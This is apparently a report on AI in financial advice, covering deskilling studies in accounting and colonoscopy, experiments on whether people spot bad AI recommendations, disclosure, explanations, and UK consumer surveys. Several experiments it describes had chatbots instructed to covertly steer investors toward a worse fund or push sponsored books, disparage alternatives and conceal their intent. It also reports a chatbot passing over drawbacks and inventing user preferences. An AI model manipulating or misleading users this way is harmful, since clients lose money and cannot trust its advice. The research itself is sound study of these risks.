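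No one noticed the loss of skill for seven years because the program worked so well. The tax agency used to query the firm's reports often, but it rarely needed to after the firm adopted the program, so the accountants had less reason to think about the rules. They seldom opened the feature that explained the program's calculations, and one recalled not paying attention during training. They began to submit reports without checking them, and when the tax agency did have a question, another accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer.

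The accountants' managers saw faster work and no errors, so they did not require outside training or test anyone's knowledge. They had asked one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach the others, but that person left soon after the managers dropped the program.

A financial advice firm could miss a decline in the same way if it judged its advisors only by their finished reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of AI drafts have a flaw and advisors catch 60% of the flaws, so 2% of clients receive flawed advice. A few years later, the tool has improved and only 3% of drafts have a flaw, but advisors catch only 40% of them, so 1.8% of clients receive flawed advice. The firm sees an improvement even though its advisors have lost skill. Then tax law changes in a way the tool handles badly, and 8% of drafts have a flaw. Now 4.8% of clients receive flawed advice, compared with 3.2%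 if the advisors had kept their old skill.

The accountants did recover. They studied the law and worked backwards from old spreadsheets to see how the program had reached its figures. The firm made training compulsory and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based this account on 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the program arrived. Two of the accountants had joined the department at around the same time as the program, so they had never learned some of the work, rather than forgotten it. The program was also far more reliable than a language model. The harm came from removing it, whereas most advisors will probably keep their tools.

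The case is still relevant to Helen because the accountants overlooked a step they didn't know existed. Her advisor is unlikely to notice that a draft omits a guarantee unless the advisor knows that old pensions sometimes have one.

### Doctors who worked without AI again

Better measurements are available for doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals often judge doctors by their *detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A doctor who can find adenomas unaided can also spot those the AI misses, much as an advisor who can read a pension file can spot a guarantee that an AI draft leaves out.

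*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the tool on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months or so afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The rate fell at all four centres, and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the change.

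Other changes at the time might explain the drop in adenoma detection. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the researchers didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

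On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI before the tool arrived, though that difference could be chance. It could mean either that the doctors had got worse and AI only partly made up for it, or that the patients had fewer adenomas to find. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

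Even if the fall was real, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten much, since people are unlikely to lose skills built up over 28 years in about three months. They may instead have got used to the markers and searched less thoroughly without them. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI. An advisor with this habit might no longer open Helen's 1993 letter, even though they could still understand it.

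Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions. They were replying to correspondents including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter was also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

### Longer studies found no clear loss

A Norwegian trial measured how doctors performed after they stopped using AI altogether (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

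| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results were significantly different after AI than before it. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but most of their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

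The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If AI changes how doctors search rather than what they know, the effect may wear off once they stop using it. This is only partly reassuring for advisors, who would normally keep using AI every day.

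In Japan, Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had high detection rates at the start kept improving at colonoscopies without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors tend to improve with practice, and the study could not show whether they would have improved more if AI had not been introduced.

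*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Its nine main studies included the Polish one but not the Norwegian or Japanese ones, which make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely, at least among experienced doctors.

### Trainees who never learn

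Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire a skill in the first place. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) calls this "never-skilling", to distinguish it from the loss of skill among experienced doctors. The accounting firm example suggests why the difference matters. Experienced staff who have lost a skill may remember enough to relearn it, and know roughly what they have forgotten. A trainee has neither advantage, and may eventually work at a firm where nobody is left to teach it.

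Trainees may also be poor judges of what they have learned. Sutton and colleagues describe research by Dowling and Leech at a large audit firm, where junior staff thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the software let them finish tasks easily. More experienced colleagues doubted that the junior staff could manage without it. In a study by Stensjö (2020), junior auditors admitted they didn't really understand what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

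These are mostly people's impressions, and measuring the effect requires a comparison group. Suppose trainee advisors catch 30% of flaws when they start and 45% after two years with an AI tool. If similar trainees without the tool go from 30% to 60%, the tool has halved the first group's improvement. Comparing the first group only with its own earlier results would show the improvement but miss this loss.

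In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' first colonoscopies in the study took place, on average, about 17 months before those in the final period. That practice might have been expected to improve their detection rate, but the trial had no similar doctors who never used AI, so nobody can tell whether the tool held them back. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final period.

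### Which skills advisors can safely hand over

People can lose some skills without harm. Few drivers of automatic cars need to know how to change gear, for example. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who use AI are reallocating their skills, practising less of what the tool does reliably and paying more attention to the rest. They say this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or misleading.

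An advisor needs to preserve the skills used to check a recommendation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants had stopped following what happened at each step, keeping up with the rules, and examining the results. Helen's advisor would need to do all three, which means knowing which facts could reverse a recommendation, being able to find them in her original papers or by asking her, and knowing what current products and tax rules allow.

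The advisor can leave exact calculations to software but still needs to estimate. Suppose Helen's guarantee would turn her £180,000 into an income of 9% a year, while the market offers 7%. The guarantee is then worth about £3,600 a year for life once she retires. If the new pension's charges are half a percentage point lower, she saves about £900 a year at first. An advisor who can make this rough comparison can see that the transfer is probably a mistake without projecting her savings by hand.

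It is therefore reasonable for Devon Klumb to think that new advisors can skip entering the inputs, as long as they know what the inputs are and question the results. But that condition is hard to meet, as the accounting firm's experience shows. Its accountants had explanations and training available but stopped paying attention to both because they no longer did the work themselves.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly without AI and measuring how well people perform with and without it. An advice firm could have each advisor prepare one case in ten without AI, though this would take up some of the time that AI saves. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether such practice preserves skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did many colonoscopies without AI, so occasional practice may not be enough to keep people searching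 carefully.

### How to test advisors

None of these studies measured how well financial advisors work unaided before and after they adopt AI. Comparing heavy and light users within a firm would not be enough to show that AI use weakens their skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), a proposal for measuring doctors' skills, points out that people may get more help from AI on harder cases, so the help may not be the cause of poor results later. It recommends measuring people's unaided ability first, then testing them without AI on comparable cases.

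A convincing trial would recruit advisors who don't yet use AI for recommendations and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would work without AI for two years. Another would use it for every client, and the third would use it but prepare one case in ten by hand. Trainees and experienced advisors would each need their own three groups.

Every advisor would take the same kind of test at the start, after one year and after two. They would write recommendations from client files without AI, then review a set of AI drafts. Some drafts would have planted flaws, and some of the sound ones would contain surprising advice. The files would include problems like Helen's guarantee. Independent experts would mark the answers without knowing which group an advisor was in. The researchers would rotate the files between groups and years so that an easier set wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement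 in skill.

The trial would need about 450 people, before allowing for dropouts. This assumes that advisors without AI catch 60% of the planted flaws, that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, and that each advisor reviews ten flawed drafts. Because some advisors will be consistently better than others, each group would need about 75 people, and there would be three groups of trainees and three of experienced advisors.

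Two additions would help show why catch rates fell. After the final review, the researchers could ask advisors directly about the flaws they had missed, such as whether the client's old pension has any guarantees. Advisors who could find the answer and understood why it mattered would still have the knowledge but had stopped looking for such flaws. Those who couldn't answer would have lost the knowledge or never had it. The researchers could also retest everyone after a month without the tool. If experienced advisors quickly returned to their old level, AI would have changed their habits more than their ability.

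Few firms would keep a useful tool from a third of their advisors for two years, and some of those advisors would probably use a chatbot anyway. A firm that refused could still compare the other two groups to see whether preparing one case in ten by hand preserves any skill, but it would not learn how much skill advisors lose overall by using AI.

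## Experiments with clients: can they tell good AI advice from bad?

When an advisor misses a flaw in an AI draft, only the client can still catch it. Researchers have run experiments on whether people follow AI advice, whether they can judge its quality, and whether they understand how the AI produced it. Someone who does one of these may not do the others. Helen might follow a bad recommendation because she is busy, or reject a good one because she distrusts computers. She could also fully understand how a tool compares pension charges without realising that she is about to give up a guarantee.

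In the main experiments, no advisor reviewed the AI's advice before participants saw it. The results therefore apply most directly to people who use a chatbot without an advisor, and to Helen only if she reads her advisor's report much as those people read a chatbot's advice.

### A fund choice with a right answer

Greubel and colleagues gave people an investment choice that they could get wrong. In April and May 2026, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 were investors, and the rest played an advisor or a bank.

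Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They saw the fees of two funds that tracked the same index only after making this decision. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

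If an investor puts in *x* units per period, the purchase fee is *β* and the final fee is *α*, the fund pays out:

*(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index*

The index grows by the same amount whichever fund the investor picks, so only the first two terms matter:

| Invested per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

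The two funds break even at about 66.7 units. On either side of that point, one fund is a *dominated product*, meaning it leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative whatever the market does. The researchers could therefore identify mistakes without knowing how much risk the investor wanted to take, which is rarely possible when auditing whole portfolios.

Some investors chose without advice, and 64% of them picked the better fund. Others exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer investors towards a randomly chosen fund, and did not tell the investors about this. When the researchers asked the model neutrally 1,000 times, with a random investment amount each time, it identified the better fund 99% of the time.

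A third set of investors chatted with a human advisor, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund the advisor had to promote. Most of these advisors were ordinary participants, but those in one smaller group said they worked as financial advisors.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the source promoted it | Chose the better fund when the source promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
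| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional advisor | 82% | 38% |

The gap between 87% and 34% means the neutral chatbot determined the choice of at least half of its investors. It helped a great deal when it promoted the better fund, and the harm when it promoted the worse one was slightly larger than that benefit.

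Both chatbots influenced investors more than the ordinary participants did. It is less certain that they also influenced investors more than the professionals did, because only 200 investors had a professional advisor, and when the advice favoured the worse fund, the difference of three or four points could easily be chance. Professionals who earn a commission may therefore mislead clients about as effectively as a chatbot with a hidden instruction. Adding a human advisor protects Helen only if the advisor doesn't gain from the same recommendation.

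Investors were about equally able to tell good advice from bad whether it came from a chatbot or from an ordinary participant acting as advisor, but they accepted the chatbots' recommendations more readily. They rejected 35% of bad recommendations and 11% of good ones from the two chatbots combined, compared with 49% and 20% from the human advisors. In terms of signal detection theory, investors were about 0.8 standard deviations more suspicious of bad advice than of good in both cases. When a chatbot recommended the worse fund, investors avoided it less often than they would have by tossing a coin.

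The conversations were short, and most investors sent only one message. The chatbots mentioned the funds' fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for the human advisors. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who had given the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the chatbots' greater influence. GPT-5 mini had written some of the messages it rated, but a model from another company gave similar results.

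The German savings bank's customers, by contrast, followed advice more closely when a banker was involved. But they received only a recommendation for each loan, whereas GPT-5 mini could argue for a fund and answer questions. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Christoph Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. These differences would be easier to explain if researchers gave people identical messages and varied only the name of the sender.

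### Investors who were right for the wrong reason

Fund B was better for the 1,203 investors in the four main groups who put in 67 units or more per period. Without advice, 88% of them chose it, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues conclude that even people who choose well on their own are vulnerable to biased advice.

That may give these investors too much credit. Anyone who simply picks the fund with the lower percentage fee will choose fund B, which is the better fund for investments of at least 67 units but the worse one for smaller investments. Among people who invested less than 67 units, only 28% chose the better fund without advice. This is worse than guessing and is what one would expect if many people just compared the percentage fees. Some of the 88% were therefore probably right by luck and had no good argument for their choice when the chatbot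 disagreed.

Helen could make the same kind of mistake. "Move to the pension with the lower charge" is a reasonable rule for two ordinary pensions, but it fails when one pension has a guarantee. A client who relies on this rule will find a draft that recommends the cheaper pension convincing.

The people the rule misled gained the most from good advice. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, 74% to 86% of them chose it.

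### Following advice part of the way

Most financial advice involves more than two options, so clients can follow it only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far people do this. In spring 2024 they asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. All of them had real workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk.

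After choosing a portfolio, each participant saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had used the same table of returns and risks, but GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation was aggressive and GPT-4o's was conservative. Participants knew the advice came from an AI, but not which model.

The researchers scored every portfolio on a scale from 0, the conservative recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. The two groups' averages would have been 1 apart if everyone had copied the advice and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They were 0.37 apart, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's portfolios.

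Most participants followed the advice only in part. About four in five changed something after seeing it. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they went about halfway.

Advice can make a large difference even when clients follow it only partly. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the conservative one, and the participants who saw it ended up with 14 points more in those products. If Helen responded in the same way, about £25,000 more of her £180,000 would go into high-risk products simply because one tool used a different model from another. Participants who received the aggressive advice took more risk and could expect higher returns, but Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in expected return relative to risk.

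Moving halfway toward a recommendation reduces both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. The habit is useful only if people move further when the advice is better. This experiment couldn't test whether they do, because both recommendations were defensible.

### Judging an advisor by its manner

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared what people thought of an AI advisor with how much it had helped them. The researchers recruited 64 people through a university and analysed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short profile, such as a cautious person who wanted steady dividends. A chatbot based on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time.

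The researchers compared participants' rankings of the four shares with a financial expert's. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The average score was 0.11 when the chatbot ignored the investor's preferences and 0.31 when it used what it had learned about them. In the latter case, participants averaged 0.48 if the chatbot had understood most of their preferences, but −0.23 if it had not, which means they tended to favour the less suitable shares.

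The negative score is worrying because these participants had the description in front of them and could have corrected the chatbot. Helen is supposed to catch errors in the draft because she knows her own life. Judging from the averages, however, this group had only about seven people. People may also notice more quickly when software misunderstands their own lives than when it misunderstands a character they are playing.

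Participants barely distinguished between the better and worse versions of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they rated both versions' knowledge of the shares at 5.7 on average. They felt about equally well understood by both, though only one was using their preferences. The better version scored clearly higher on only one of seven questions, which asked whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed.

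A second group compared two versions, one outgoing and agreeable, the other careful and more anxious. Participants ranked the shares better with the careful version (0.26 against 0.12) but were more willing to use the outgoing one in future (5.5 against 4.9). The outgoing version used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people may put more trust in the advisor that gives them worse advice. The evidence that people preferred the outgoing version is stronger than the evidence that it gave them worse advice. Only 31 people ranked shares in this part of the study, and the researchers don't report that the difference in their rankings was statistically significant.

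The fund experiment is a larger test of whether satisfaction reflects quality. Investors whom the neutral chatbot had steered towards the better fund rated its advice 4.08 out of 5, while those steered towards the worse fund rated it 3.75. A firm could notice such a difference across hundreds of clients, and Greubel and colleagues suggest using low ratings to trigger an audit. But a firm can learn very little from one client's satisfaction, since people were fairly satisfied with bad advice too.

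Some clients also resist AI advice because they overrate their own choices. Choi and colleagues asked 400 participants to compare their original portfolio with the AI's. 27% thought that their own had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, but this was true of only 3%. People with this mistaken belief moved 14% of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked for the comparison after people had decided, so some may have been justifying their decision.

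### Telling clients about a conflict of interest

An obvious remedy for biased advice is to tell clients who profits from it. In Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, sellers gain less from bias when clients are wary, so disclosure should help if it makes clients warier.

Greubel and colleagues tested whether disclosure helps by presenting one chatbot as the bank's. Investors learned that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34% when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. The groups were too small to rule out that disclosure protected as many as nine investors in 100 or misled as many as seven more. But disclosure clearly did not undo most of the 29-point drop that the neutral chatbot caused.

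However, investors did not learn from the disclosure how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so even a suspicious investor couldn't tell which way to correct for it. Helen would be in the same position if she read at the end of her report that her advisor's firm earns more from some funds than from others.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a much more specific disclosure. The researchers had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, which listed sponsored books first, 22% of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61% did.

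Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some of the books. The researchers also labeled each of these books "Sponsored". In this group, 56% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% without the warning and labels. The difference could be due to chance, as the results are consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of about 12 points. Even a 12-point drop would remove less than a third of the chatbot's advantage over the search engine.

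The warning and labels helped people identify the promoted books but barely changed what they chose. The researchers asked participants which books, if any, the system had favoured, and scored the share of their answers that were correct. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The average score rose from 18% to 35% with the warning and labels.

How the chatbot persuaded people may explain this. It wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, which it often described flatly or with caveats. Disparaging the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored books did. A label shows which book has a sponsor, but it doesn't supply what the chatbot left out about the rest. In a draft for Helen, the equivalent would be a warm paragraph on the firm's own fund and one dull sentence on each competitor.

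When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, it was less persuasive but its persuasion was harder to notice. 
In this condition, 41% of people chose a sponsored book, and the detection score fell below 10%.

Salvi and colleagues also revealed everything at the end and let people swap their book for $1. Across the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. This is less troubling than it would be with investments, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and people may have liked them just as much. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but it doesn't show that those choices were bad.

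Both experiments suggest that disclosure alone is weak protection. Greubel and colleagues prefer that firms screen recommendations for dominated products before clients see them. Such screening would have blocked the worse fund in their experiment, but it would not detect a bias toward one of three funds that cost about the same, or a transfer that lowers costs but gives up a guarantee.

### Explaining how the AI decided

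Knowing the reasons for a recommendation might help a client spot a bad one. Choi and colleagues gave half of their participants a short paragraph explaining how the recommended portfolio balanced stability against returns. About 41% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in the portfolios of people who saw an explanation, compared with 32% for people who didn't. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation made people more critical.

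Unlike that experiment, a much larger one included wrong answers that an explanation could expose. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications. An algorithm had approved or refused each application, and participants decided whether to accept or challenge its decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

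Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were refusals that the researchers designed to be wrong in different ways. In one, the algorithm used incorrect data, recording a debt collection that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it refused someone because of a single fact about past debts, despite an income of £180,000 and little use of existing credit. In the third, it ignored an applicant's income of £280,000.

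All participants saw the applicant's profile and an explanation of the decision. The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm. A fuller explanation covered only the data the algorithm had used, but showed how much each item mattered and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third version added the exact rule the algorithm had followed. The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly.

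| Algorithm's decision | List of available data | Data used and how much each item mattered | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal that relied too much on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | 36% | 31% |

Fuller explanations made people slightly better at spotting wrong data but considerably worse at spotting bad reasoning. A fourth version had similar effects. It showed how much each item mattered, but not where the data came from or how other applicants compared.

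Between 83% and 85% of people who received the fuller explanations could name the factor that mattered most in the algorithm's decisions, compared with 67% of people who saw only the list of data. They were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% to 78%, against 72%). Yet they judged fewer decisions correctly overall, which suggests that understanding how an AI reached its answer is a different skill from judging whether the answer is right.

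Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the algorithm's logic led people to check whether it had followed its own rule, when they should have asked whether the rule was sensible. The last two columns support this, because those explanations differed only in the exact rule. The simplest explanation also had the advantage of listing facts the algorithm had not used, which may have reminded people of an income that the fuller explanations left out.

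Helen's problem is most like the third error, which people found hardest. If her report explained in detail how the tool compared the charges on two pensions, she might check the comparison and find nothing wrong. A list of all the information the tool had about her pension might help her more. If the list included the guarantee, she could ask why the recommendation didn't mention it. If the guarantee was missing from the list, she might remember the letter.

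The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether even the simplest explanation was better than none. Errors were also far more common than they would be in practice. Anyone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored four out of five. Nearly all participants accepted the correct refusal, so they weren't simply following that rule. But signal detection theory predicts that they would catch a smaller share of the errors if only one decision in 20 were wrong.

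### What financial literacy adds

Greubel and colleagues asked investors four standard questions about money. In one, a £1,000 investment falls by 40% in the first year and rises by 40% in the next. The investor has lost money, because £600 plus 40% is £840.

When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer was associated with about a five-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better fund. When it promoted the better fund, correct answers made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who knew more were better at recognising bad advice, not just more suspicious of all advice.

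The benefit was small, however. Someone with four correct answers would be about ten points more likely to resist than someone with two, whereas the neutral chatbot cut correct choices by 29 points. The researchers also didn't test financial teaching. People who know more about money may differ in other ways that protect them, so a course might help by more or less than these figures suggest. The average investor got 3.5 of the four questions right, so the study could show little about the effect of greater knowledge.

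Knowledge might help clients more at an earlier stage, when they answer the advisor's questions. Takayanagi and colleagues had participants play investors and answer a chatbot's questions. Some confused growth shares with value shares, or didn't know which industries rise and fall with the economy. They gave wrong or contradictory answers, and the chatbot sometimes filled the gaps with preferences they had never expressed. A human expert who interviewed people playing the same investors captured 85% of the investors' preferences, compared with 70% for the chatbots. For the investor who liked taking risks and investing in undervalued companies, the expert captured 89% and the chatbots about 53%. An advisor who notices that a client is confused can help them answer.

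### A few pence at stake

The investors had very little money at stake in choosing a fund. With average returns, picking the wrong one would have cost someone who invested 45 units per period about 4p, and someone who invested 100 about 6p. The human advisors had £2.50 at stake in the same choice. Athey and colleagues' theory of effort predicts that people will check very little when they have so little to lose. Investors might have asked more than one question if their own savings had been at risk.

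Larger stakes don't always protect people, though. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research in which buyers were spending real money, but Indian life insurance agents who earned commissions still recommended dominated products, and brokers sold dominated securities when they profited from it. A quarter of a percentage point is also easy to overlook on a pension, even though it costs Helen £450 a year.

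The other experiments had similar limits. The Korean pension was imaginary, although participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $20) depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. The e-books cost less than $10 each, and the credit applicants were fictional. Each experiment also took place in one sitting, so none could show whether people learn to recognise a biased advisor after several bad recommendations or come to trust it more.

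Online participants may be unusually comfortable with AI. About half of the investors who had a chatbot in the fund experiment used generative AI daily or almost daily. Half of all the investors were 29 or younger, and Helen is twice that age. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, investors were about six percentage points less likely to choose the better one for each additional ten years of age, after accounting for differences in education, occupation and financial literacy. Very few of the investors were close to retirement, so the experiment can't show whether this pattern continues to Helen's age.

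## What surveys show about consumers and advisors

Surveys include far more people of Helen's age than the experiment on funds did. They can also show whether clients know their advisor uses AI and what they expect to happen if AI advice goes wrong. But surveys record only what people say, and many of the companies that pay for them sell financial advice or AI.

### How much people trust and use AI

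The largest survey is the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, for which the consultancy Yonder questioned 5,026 UK adults online in April 2026 as part of the Mills Review. Of those surveyed, 26% thought tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% thought they were unreliable. Mills describes the 26% as people who trust these tools for financial advice, but the question was about reliability.

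Three months later, the FCA published a much higher figure in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, with 56% of respondents trusting AI tools. Fewer trusted TV and radio (47%) or social media influencers (29%). The respondents were 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year.

Age explains part of the difference. In the April survey, 37% of people aged 25 to 34 considered AI tools reliable for financial advice, compared with 21% of people in Helen's age group, 55 to 64. The rest probably comes from the July survey's focus on people interested in investing, and from its wording, since someone can trust a chatbot in general without thinking its financial advice is reliable.

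People also trust AI more for some tasks than for others. Among AI users in the April survey, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly and 71% to give useful guidance, but only 27% trusted it to admit when it doesn't know something and 23% to avoid giving misleading information. These views match the audits fairly well. The AI advice in them was often fluent and broadly sound but could ignore important facts about a client.

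Estimates of how many people use AI for financial questions vary even more. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey conducted with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice. The table compares the survey's result with three others.

| Source | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, April | UK adults who manage any of their own finances | Used AI for at least one task | 16% |
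| Kemp | US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year | Sought it from AI | 18% |
| Almazora | US adults aged 25 to 75 who make or share their household's financial decisions | Asked a chatbot about their finances | 48% |
| FCA, July | Less experienced UK investors aged 18 to 40 | Used AI for help with investing | About 80% |

Gallup's 18% is a share of the roughly three quarters of Americans who had sought guidance, so it equals about 14% of all adults. Someone who asked a chatbot what an index fund is might count that as a question about their finances but not as seeking guidance. The meaning of a headline such as MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* therefore depends on the question people answered.

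### Misunderstanding the tool and misunderstanding the protection

Helen would be wrong to think that a chatbot could take account of her guarantee without seeing the 1993 letter, or that she could get compensation if she followed a chatbot's advice and lost the guarantee. The first mistake would be about the tool, and the second about her protection.

The young investors in the FCA's July survey knew more about AI's limitations than about whether they were protected when using it. Most knew that AI can provide inaccurate information (73%) and that they should check the sources it refers to (86%). But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation or help from the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong.

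Since 73% and 44% add up to 117%, at least 17% of people both knew that AI can be wrong and thought it was regulated. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that regulated advice can also be wrong. Others may have been thinking of a tool built to give financial advice, which the FCA says would probably be within its remit.

Although 86% of respondents recognised the need to check sources, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output. At least 24% must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that many people know checking is recommended but don't consider it essential.

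In the April survey, Yonder asked people what they could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose AI tool for advice about investment options. The possible answers were complaining to the firm, complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service, neither (the correct answer), or "don't know".

| Group | Correct | Chose at least one wrong answer | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 21% | 39% |
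| People who have used AI | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| People who have used AI for their finances | 39% | 41% | 20% |

Mills emphasises that only 40% of people answered correctly, but most of the rest said they didn't know. People who used AI for their finances were about as likely as everyone else to be right, but they were much less likely to say they didn't know and about twice as likely to be wrong. A false sense of protection may have encouraged them to use AI, or using it without trouble may have made them feel protected.

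In focus groups that the FCA ran in London and Leeds a month earlier, many participants also assumed that safeguards were in place. They knew little about which services the regulator covers.

The same people often have both misunderstandings. Yonder identified a group of regular AI users who trusted AI to avoid misleading them or to admit what it doesn't know. In this group, 39% thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of regular users who didn't trust AI in this way.

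A false belief about protection can make checking advice seem less worthwhile, even though it doesn't stop anyone from recognising bad advice. Suppose Helen thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot's advice would cost her £10,000, an average loss of £500. Paying an accountant £200 to check the advice makes sense. But if she wrongly believes that a compensation scheme would repay 80% of any loss, she expects to lose only £100 on average, so she skips the check.

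Nobody has shown that people with this false belief are worse at catching flawed recommendations. Researchers could test this by adding the question about complaints to an experiment like the one with two funds. If people who expected compensation rejected the worse fund as often as everyone else, correcting their belief would do little to improve their choices, though it would still prepare them for what happens after a loss.

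### People with advisors and unchecked answers

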